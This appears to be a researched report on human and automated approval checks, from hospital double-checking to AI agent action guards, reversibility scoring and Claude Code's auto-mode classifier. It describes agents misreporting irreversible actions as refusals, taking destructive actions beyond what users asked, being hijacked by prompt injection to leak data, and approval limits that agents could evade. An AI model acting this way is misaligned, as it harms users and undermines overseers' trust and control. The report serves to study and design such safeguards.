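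The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers some of the most serious consequences of a false match. The stadium can apologize and let the visitor in, but a wrongful arrest or deportation may do harm that nobody can fully undo. A second check can delay the police when they are looking for a dangerous suspect, but that is a better argument for an emergency exception like the Air Force's than for exempting a whole area of work.

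The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, along with the other requirements for this class of high-risk systems, but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Systems already on the market or in use before the new date come under the rule only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private stadium that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the system's design may never need the second person.

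## Double-checking medicines in hospitals

A nurse cannot take back an injection. Staff can sometimes counteract a wrong dose, for example by giving sugar after too much insulin, but only if they notice in time. Many hospitals therefore require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed redundancy from engineering without testing whether it worked for nurses. Researchers have since tested double-checking more directly than most two-person rules. Second checks have caught extra errors in some simulations but have shown little benefit on real wards.

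### How a medicine gets onto the list

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit, publishes a list of "high-alert" medicines. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines these as drugs with a heightened risk of seriously harming patients when someone uses them in error, whether or not such errors are common.

The first list, in 1989, had six drugs. For the 2024 version, 100 practitioners reviewed the previous list and suggested additions, according to NABP, an association of pharmacy regulators. ISMP also used error reports and expert opinion. The main addition was tranexamic acid, an injection that controls bleeding. Hospitals often store it near anesthetics that come in similar vials. ISMP estimates that about 50% of patients die when someone injects it near the spinal cord by mistake.

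Each hospital decides which medicines two people must check, so a drug on this list may not need a second nurse. Hospitals can also restrict access to a drug or add automated alerts. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) compared the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All the trusts required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where the second person also guards against theft. About 78% required them for children's medicines and 77% for intravenous medicines, but only 38% for intravenous fluids.

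Halligan and colleagues suggest that these differences arose because hospitals added medicines to their double-checking lists after local errors. If a patient receives the wrong fluid, for instance, the hospital may start double-checking fluids. This is understandable, but if a hospital adds to its list after every error and never removes anything, the list will eventually include many medicines for which a second check does little good.

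### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a doctor orders 5 units of insulin. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, confirms who the patient is, and examines the vial and syringe, all without hearing what the first nurse found. If the dose depends on a calculation, the second nurse redoes the calculation from the beginning. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* adds questions that go beyond the order, such as whether the dose suits the patient's weight and test results, whether the patient has an allergy, and whether the pump settings are right.

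In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to confirm it. The colleague now expects to see 5 units and may not notice if the syringe holds a different amount. One medication safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask what the drug is. Of the 82 hospital policies, 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% explained how to do a double check or why independence matters.

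The number of errors that get through depends heavily on whether the second nurse checks independently. Suppose each nurse working alone misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 wrong doses, the first nurse misses 100. If the second nurse's check is fully independent, it misses 10% of those, so ten wrong doses (1%) reach patients. If the second nurse merely repeats the first one's judgment, all 100 (10%) reach patients.

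Most real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of errors each nurse misses alone, and c the share of the first nurse's misses that the second nurse accepts without really checking. Together they miss m × (c + (1 − c) × m). With m at 10%:

| Share of misses the second nurse simply accepts | Wrong doses that reach patients, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | about 33 |
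| 50% | 55 |
| 90% | 91 |
| 100% | 100 |

A primed check can be worse than no check. If the first nurse is less careful because a colleague will also look, and misses 15% of wrong doses instead of 10%, a colleague who always agrees lets through 150 of every 1,000 wrong doses, compared with 100 if there were no second check.

Two nurses working independently can still make the same mistake. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second nurse will rarely make the same slip but may well misread the same label. Clearer labels would do more good than a third nurse, who would add little, just as another check based on the wrong schedule would have added little at Minot.

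ISMP is more optimistic. It cites studies in which double checks detected up to 95% of errors, and calculates that this would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But the 95% comes from studies of pharmacies, where staff check prescriptions under different conditions. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, object that none of the research ISMP relied on took place on a nursing unit. ISMP also lists a simulation in which nurses using a checklist for the second check caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors. They caught 80% when the checklist included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identity.

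### What happened on children's wards

Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing, so the count included minor errors.

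Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 of them, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors or their potential severity.

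The estimate was imprecise, partly because only 231 doses lacked a complete double check. It was compatible with double-checking reducing the odds of an error by 35% or increasing them by 21%. The study is good evidence that primed checks had no large benefit at this hospital, but it included too few independent checks (36) to judge whether they work.

For another 1,577 doses, policy let the nurse decide whether to ask for a second check, and nurses asked about a quarter of the time. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps a second nurse helps more when the first has a real doubt and asks for help. But nurses also asked more often when they were not doing several tasks at once, and the calmer conditions may have prevented some errors by themselves.

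### What happened in simulations

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested double-checking with a simulated patient. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to a single or a double check and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Double-checking pairs found the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single checks. They found the wrong vial every time, compared with 54% for single checks.

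These are large differences, but the trial was small. The wrong-dose result rests on seven pairs in one group and two in the other, and could be due to chance. Also, the double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, so nurses may simply have been more careful with insulin. Even with two nurses checking, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse reassured a colleague who had been right to worry.

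In March 2026, Westbrook and colleagues published a randomized trial that required the second check to be independent. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 simulations. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order. The nurses found 77.7% of the planted errors with double checks and 66.3% with single checks.

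If the two nurses had been independent and equally careful, the pair should have found about 89% of the errors. They achieved only about half of the possible gain. Some errors may have been hard for everyone to spot, but the researchers also found signs of social loafing, which Sagan calls social shirking. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking did not significantly improve their results (73% with single checks and 67% with double checks). Experienced nurses improved from 63% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks.

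Westbrook writes that nurses in this trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This figure must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs found more errors overall. Hospitals should care mainly about the pair's result, because an error that either nurse catches does not reach the patient.

Double-checking went worse in other simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses made 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong but did not notice the error.

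### Why the results differ

The systematic review by Koyama and four colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies, only three of good quality. In one, from a Finnish hospital, double-checking was associated with less than half the odds of an error. Another was the trial by Douglass and colleagues, which the review counted as showing no significant association. The third measured only how often nurses followed the rules. The review concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

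An older trial in the review was the largest test on real wards. It lasted 46 weeks and covered more than 129,000 doses of low-risk medicines on three Australian wards for elderly patients. One ward switched from double to single checks, another switched from single to double, and the third always double-checked. Staff recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The true rates were probably higher, because some kinds of error were found only if somebody reported them.

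Much of the disagreement makes sense given the kind of check the nurses did. In the two randomized simulations that compared one nurse with two, the nurses mostly did the checks they were asked to, and in the 2026 trial those checks were independent. On the Sydney wards, nurses nearly always found a second person but almost never checked independently. Koyama and colleagues point out that even in the trial by Douglass and colleagues, pairs found both planted errors more often when they checked independently than when one nurse had primed the other.

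Better training might not close this gap. The Sydney hospital already had a detailed policy with a flow chart. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Nurses in the 2026 trial also said independent checks were not feasible on busy wards. A hospital that adopts a double-check rule because of the simulation results may therefore get mostly primed checks, whose benefit is doubtful.

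### The case for keeping double checks

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using the checks selectively. The scarcity of evidence doesn't show that the checks fail, particularly for rare disasters. None of the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed measured harm to patients. If a fatal mix-up happens once in 100,000 doses, a study of 5,000 doses has a 95% chance of including none, so it can't show whether double-checking prevents them.

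A single check also costs little compared with a death or a permanent injury. In the Sydney study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which cost about A$6 in wages. Suppose one dose in 10,000 of a dangerous drug contains an error that would cause harm worth A$1 million (an invented figure, and a crude way to value an injury). An independent check that catches half of these errors saves an average of A$50 per dose, far more than it costs. A primed check that catches 5% saves A$5, slightly less than it costs. If the same error would cause only A$10,000 of harm, even the independent check saves 50 cents per dose.

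### The case for a shorter list

The time spent on second checks adds up because hospitals give so many doses. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the checks took up 133 nursing hours a day at the Sydney hospital. That doesn't include the time spent looking for a second nurse, which Konwinski and colleagues measured at a children's hospital in Michigan. The search took between 2 and 32 minutes and averaged 7.5. During the search the patient waited for the medicine, and the first nurse's computer stayed locked until somebody signed.

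The Michigan hospital then let nurses in its pediatric intensive care unit give most of these medicines after a single check, but kept the old rules for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. Konwinski and colleagues first reported that the error rate fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. Their later analysis of almost 38,000 doses over 40 months found no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay, so the early fall may have been chance. Both error findings depend on staff reports, and a single check leaves one fewer person to notice and report an error. Still, the results don't suggest that the change made care more dangerous.

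*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborns. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. These results are weak support for longer lists of drugs to double-check, because the units probably differed in other ways, such as how diligently they reported errors. Otherwise, it is hard to see why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none.

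ISMP wants fewer double checks, used where a second person adds the most. Barcode scanning is better at confirming the drug, dose and patient, but a second nurse may be the best protection against a wrongly programmed pump or a line connected to the wrong port. In one ISMP example, a hospital might find that several people and a computer all calculate a cancer patient's body surface area, while nobody checks that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle. Having one of those people check the day instead would cover that gap without adding work.

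English researchers Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, plan to test a shorter list by replacing routine double checks with single checks in six hospital services, excluding cancer care. This first study is too small to compare error rates reliably, but it should help them design a randomized trial. Newly qualified and temporary nurses will be encouraged to prepare and check the medicine themselves, and to ask a colleague for help with specific difficulties, such as a complex calculation.

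## Sorting an AI agent's actions by reversibility

A hospital knows which medicines it stocks, so it can decide in advance which ones a second nurse must check. An AI agent may open a web page, edit a file and send a message within a minute, and nobody can list beforehand every action it might take. The software that runs the agent therefore has to sort actions while the agent works, and interrupt a person only for those that seem to need approval.

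### The action guard in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files for a user. The user first edits or accepts a written plan, and every action then passes through an "action guard" before an agent carries it out. The developers labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible.

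Suppose a user wants a parking permit from a city's website. The agent scrolls to find the application form. Scrolling is labeled "never irreversible", so the guard allows it without asking the user. The agent then tries to upload a scan of the user's driver's license. Uploading a file is labeled "always irreversible", presumably because the user can't count on getting a file back from someone else's computer. The guard stops the agent and asks the user whether to allow the upload.

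Then the agent tries to click a button. Some clicks open a help page and others submit an application, so clicking is "maybe irreversible". The guard sends the proposed click to a language model, which decides whether the user has to approve it. The model should probably let the agent continue if the button is labeled "Next", but it should require approval if the label is "Submit and pay".

A fixed label is the same every time, so developers can check it in advance and a deceptive web page cannot change it. The language model judges the hard cases, which are common on the web because an agent does much of its work by clicking. Mozannar and colleagues had the system approve every action automatically when they measured how well the agents complete tasks on their own, so those results do not measure how well the model sorts clicks.

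### How well models judge a click

For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Safe actions have only trivial effects, such as typing a review without posting it. Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding a product to a shopping cart. High-risk actions, such as posting the review, sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences and may affect other people. The high-risk label therefore also covers some reversible actions, such as booking a test drive, which the user could normally cancel.

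Each model received the web page and a proposed action and had to choose the label. Zheng and colleagues used four sets of test actions, including one from rarely visited websites and one from kinds of website absent from the training data. Most models saw the page both as text and as a screenshot. The table gives the lowest and highest results across these conditions.

| Model | All actions labeled correctly | High-risk actions labeled correctly |
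|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46–68% | 26–51% |
| GPT-4o | 39–69% | 24–55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40–58% | 56–80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training on WebGuard | 27–43% | 14–22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training on WebGuard | 75–88% | 67–90% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, recognized at most about half of the high-risk actions. GPT-4o-mini recognized more of them, but in one condition it labeled only 6.5% of the low-risk actions correctly, probably because it called many of them high-risk. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised the share of high-risk actions it recognized across all the tests from 20% to 76%. The trained model did worst on social and entertainment websites, which Zheng and colleagues had kept out of its training.

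Even 76% is too low for a guard that works alone. Zheng and colleagues consider 95% intolerable for payments and legal commitments, since one risky action in 20 would still get through. A user could set the guard to stop low-risk actions too, which would catch any high-risk action the model mislabeled as low-risk. But the dataset has about twice as many low-risk actions as high-risk ones, so a guard that labeled everything correctly would interrupt the user three times as often.

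The models also raised false alarms. One was for an intermediate step in a US passport application. Models often label such steps high-risk, even though nothing is final until the agent clicks "Submit". Another was for a "Checkout" button, which on many sites only opens the page where the customer enters payment details. In both cases the wording suggests a commitment that the click does not make, so judging the risk correctly requires knowing what the site will do next.

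### Newer tools and models

WebGuard's models are old, and newer ones may do much better at the same task. A more recent study by Waghmare and Sufi suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the labels. They sorted 536 agent tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They suggest letting an agent use tools in the first two classes without approval, but having it notify somebody after a restorable action. Compensable actions would need either approval or a budget agreed in advance. A person would approve each hard-to-recover action, and the agent would never take an irreversible one on its own authority.

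Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a class for 148. Only 75 of these matched the original label, while 67 were in a more severe class and six in a milder one. Sufi helped write the scheme, so this was not an independent test. But it shows how much a tool's class depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change before someone reverses it, or who has the authority to restore the old version. Two companies that make different assumptions could use the same five words and still require approval for different actions.

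A tool's name may not be enough to tell whether its action can be undone. For example, Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. Labeling "close tab" as reversible is therefore correct for only some pages.

An action that seems only to read can do permanent harm. An attacker can trick an agent that has just read a private document into putting the document's contents in the web address it opens next. To the user this looks like visiting a page, but the attacker now has the data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions different rules would have stopped. A rule requiring approval before any action that changes data stopped the harmful action in 18 of 29 successful attacks. A rule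 that also treated outgoing requests as irreversible once the agent had read data stopped all 29, with only nine more approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. It stopped the other 11 attacks because it treated web visits as possible leaks, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) propose sorting an agent's actions by both reversibility and impact. Their software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. They warn that the software delays safe actions if it has too few categories, and that the rules take a lot of time to maintain if it has too many.

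AI companies also train their models to be careful, so that less depends on the sorting. Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It also required them to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions or deletions that lose data. According to Tenten, a site for developers, the rate of unintended behavior in OpenAI's internal computer-use test was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra.

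An automated check called Auto-Review reduced these rates further, to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. It removed about four-fifths of Sol's unintended behavior but only a quarter of Astra's. Perhaps the mistakes a more careful model still makes are also the hardest for a reviewer to spot. These rates measure bad behavior on a company's own test. They don't measure how often a model stops to confirm a purchase, a message or a deletion when it should, which a user would need to know before removing the action guard.

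Whoever reviews an agent's work should read the record of its actions and not just its summary, because the summary can be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found that agents sometimes take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. In one example task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that such a seat exists before it cancels anything. If it cancels first and then reports that it cannot complete the request, the customer has lost the old seat as well.

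### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual requests an agent makes to its tools, from customers who use Anthropic's models through its public API. About 0.8% of these calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the labels. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers could not inspect the calls directly, but they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. If Claude recognized only 40% of the irreversible calls, about the same rate as the 2025 models in WebGuard, and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 2%. False alarms would instead make the estimate too high, and because the share is so small, mislabeling even a small fraction of the many harmless calls would change it substantially.

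Claude also judged each call separately. It could see the conversation leading up to the call, but Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one session, so Claude could not tell how an agent's actions combined or whether somebody reversed them later. Some of the calls may have been tests with no real effect.

Finally, software engineering accounts for almost half of the sample. Programmers can usually restore old versions of their files, so their agents should have an unusually low share of irreversible actions. Programming agents also make many calls per task, which gives them extra weight in a sample of calls. Waghmare and Sufi's replay covered tasks such as banking, travel and customer service, and their stricter rule would have required approval for about 22% of the calls in harmless runs. That rule also covers compensable actions, so the 22% isn't directly comparable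 with the 0.8%. Still, 0.8% is a poor basis for planning approvals at a company whose agents issue refunds.

Sorting is also harder when few actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 80 are irreversible. A model that recognizes 76% of these stops 61 and misses 19. If it also wrongly stops 5% of the reversible calls, the user gets another 496 approval requests, and only about one request in nine concerns an irreversible action. So many harmless requests are likely to cause approval fatigue.

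### Irreversibility budgets

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop until a person authorizes it to continue.

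The same idea could work in an office. Suppose a company gives an agent a budget of 2.0 for organizing a dinner (the scores are invented):

| Action | Score | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the guest list, which has a version history | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Email three restaurants to ask for prices | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Pay a nonrefundable deposit | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Send invitations to 80 guests | 0.7 | 2.0 |

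The agent now has to stop before ordering flowers and wait for somebody to review what it has done. The invitations have already gone out, because the total in Sahoo's formula includes the action the agent has just taken. Sahoo also requires agents to present their planned actions with the expected scores, so an attentive manager could have stepped in earlier.

In Sahoo's imagined mission, each of eight surveillance drones has a budget of 5.0, and the group shares a budget of 25.0. One drone could take five actions with the maximum score of 1 before having to stop. A budget limits how much an agent can do between reviews, but it can't replace approval for a single serious action. Sahoo has not tested whether budgets prevent harm.

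The scores also may not add up to the real loss. Deleting a file might score 0.1 because a backup exists, and deleting the backup might also score 0.1 because the original exists. An agent that does both has used only 0.2 of its budget, but the file is gone. The total can also be too high. If an agent edits 30 paragraphs of a document at 0.1 each, it uses 3.0, even though restoring one earlier version would undo them all. Recalculating the scores after every action would help in the first case, since deleting the file would score close to 1 once the backup was gone. But the software would then have to track which backup belongs to which file.

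*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a sequence by its weakest step instead of by a sum. For each tool, a person writes down in advance which other action would undo it and what would be lost. Before the agent acts, the software looks for a way to undo the action and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A refund with a small fee might score 0.9, and an action with no known undo scores 0. If any step scores below 0.80, the software refuses the action. A hundred steps at 0.9 would therefore pass. On Sahoo's scale, higher scores mean an action is harder to undo, so each of these steps might score about 0.1, and a budget of 5.0 would stop the agent after 50 steps.

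Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service with six models. Task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the strongest one fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. One likely reason is that the software refused actions outright, including some the customer wanted. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for confirmation but give no comparable results for it. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they capture the drawbacks of refusing actions better than the benefits.

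Before the agent starts, *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns the whole task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, based on the tools available. This could help a manager decide how closely to monitor the task. But any single number for a whole task can hide one disastrous step among many harmless ones.

### Making an action reversible first

The simplest solution is often to change the action so that it needs no approval yet. For example, an agent can save an email as a draft for a person to read and send. This delays the irreversible step until there is something specific to check. If nobody has time to read every draft, the mail program can hold each message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it.

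The software can save a snapshot of files and databases before the agent changes them. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an edit counts as restorable only after the software has confirmed that the snapshot exists. When the snapshot failed in their tests, the software withheld the edit. Restoring a whole snapshot can erase later work, so they also tested a narrower undo on a small database. Their program saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, and restored that value only if nobody had changed the row since. The database's own rollback command could not undo the agent's change because the tool had already made it permanent.

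Snapshots may remove fewer approval requests than one would hope. When Waghmare and Sufi added simulated snapshots to their replay, the number of requests in harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903, because only one change in those runs was a private file edit that a snapshot could fully restore. The reduction should be much larger for a programming agent, which mostly edits files.

Some systems record how to undo each step as they go. Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate "undo agent" works backward through it. Both systems are limited by the undo actions available.

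The system can also delay deletions by hiding a file first and erasing it after 30 days. Suppose that keeping the hidden files costs $20 per deletion, and that one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost $100,000. If someone always notices the mistake within the 30 days, the delay saves an average of $100 per deletion for $20. The agent must not have permission to erase hidden files early, or it could remove this protection. The delay may be unacceptable where a customer has a legal right to have personal data erased quickly.

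An agent can also work in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which its mistakes can't reach anything important. Magentic-UI runs its code and browser in sandboxed containers. Huang and Zhou point to OpenAI's programming agent Codex, which can run without asking for approval because its sandbox limits the damage. But a browser in a sandbox can still submit a form to a real website, so Magentic-UI also needs its action guard.

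### Reversibility in Singapore's guidance

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it that May (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The framework lists reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent's actions are, along with the range of things the agent can do and how independently it works. It advises organizations that use AI agents to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions" (IMDA, 2026).

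The framework describes several levels of human involvement. At one level, a person approves every action, while at another, the agent asks for approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. A payment limit is easy to program and does not depend on a model's judgment, but an agent could stay below it by making several smaller payments. IMDA also recommends regularly auditing the human approvers, including how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since an approver who accepts every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

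Scientists, companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 to set priorities for AI safety research. They agreed that the amount of human oversight should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also want whoever controls an agent's environment to be able to reverse what the agent has done, since stopping the agent does not undo it.

They would let organizations relax approval for agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable for reversible actions, but an agent's record on those is weak evidence about irreversible ones. As with GitLab's routine changes, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%. If only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, the agent would need to take about 37,500 actions to accumulate 300 irreversible ones.

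## Human and automated approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. At first it asked the developer to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March 2026, called this a safe default but noted that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away. It introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, after a study in which the classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than people did.

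### The permission modes

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes, which differ in what Claude may do without asking and in who decides about the rest.

| Mode | What runs without approval | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mainly reading files | The user approves or rejects each one |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletions in the project folder | The user approves or rejects each one |
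| Plan | Research, but no edits to the project | The user approves the written plan or asks for changes |
| Auto | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | The classifier allows or blocks each one |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code denies them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Almost nothing is left to check, so Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments |

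Auto mode is now the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for American health data still start in manual mode.

Users can add their own rules to a mode. For example, a company can leave auto mode on but require a person's approval whenever Claude sends code to the shared repository. This gives the company a tiered system, but it has to decide for itself which actions need a person's approval.

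### What the classifier receives and blocks

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows reading and most edits inside the project folder without a further check. These actions are mostly two-way doors, since the developer can review the edits and reverse them with version control. Most other actions, including most commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). Claude lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and tries to delete them. The classifier should block the deletion, because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude then gets the reason and can look for a safer way, or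 ask.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude proposes. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not receive the contents of files or web pages Claude has read, since these may contain an attacker's instructions. These exclusions make the classifier's review more independent, although the classifier and the agent are both Anthropic's models and may miss the same problems.

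Withholding information from the classifier also makes some actions harder to judge. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by having Claude Code check for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them and pass the result to the classifier.

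Many of the blocked actions are hard to undo, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting a project's shared history or sending private data outside the company. Others weaken security, such as by turning off logging. The classifier also blocks some reversible actions that could cause widespread damage, including releases to a live service, unless the user has clearly authorized them.

Auto mode hands decisions back to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. For some especially destructive deletions, such as erasing the home folder, Claude Code asks the user directly if a terminal is available. If nobody responds within two minutes, it denies the deletion, so an unattended session can continue without it.

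### The study of August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

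Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that the testers blocked.

Requiring approval from these testers as well as the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their usual rate they would have caught about 16, so these commands were probably harder for people too.

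Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned testers to see the command early or late. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session.

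Part of the problem may be what the prompts contain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had been approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

People did much better in an experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. They had only 18 prompts, each in everyday language, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep them alert. The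 actions were also milder than the commands in Anthropic's study, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. It sent all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. A classifier that detects a problem can therefore lose much of its benefit if a person then makes the decision. Claude Code avoids some of this loss by blocking the action first and involving the user only if it keeps blocking actions.

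Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose and may not have known which commands were normal for the project. A developer with a live customer database would probably be more careful. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in routine prompts, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a particular developer would do.

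The study also doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. Without that figure, the 89% means little, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval when they work on live systems. Those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

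### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

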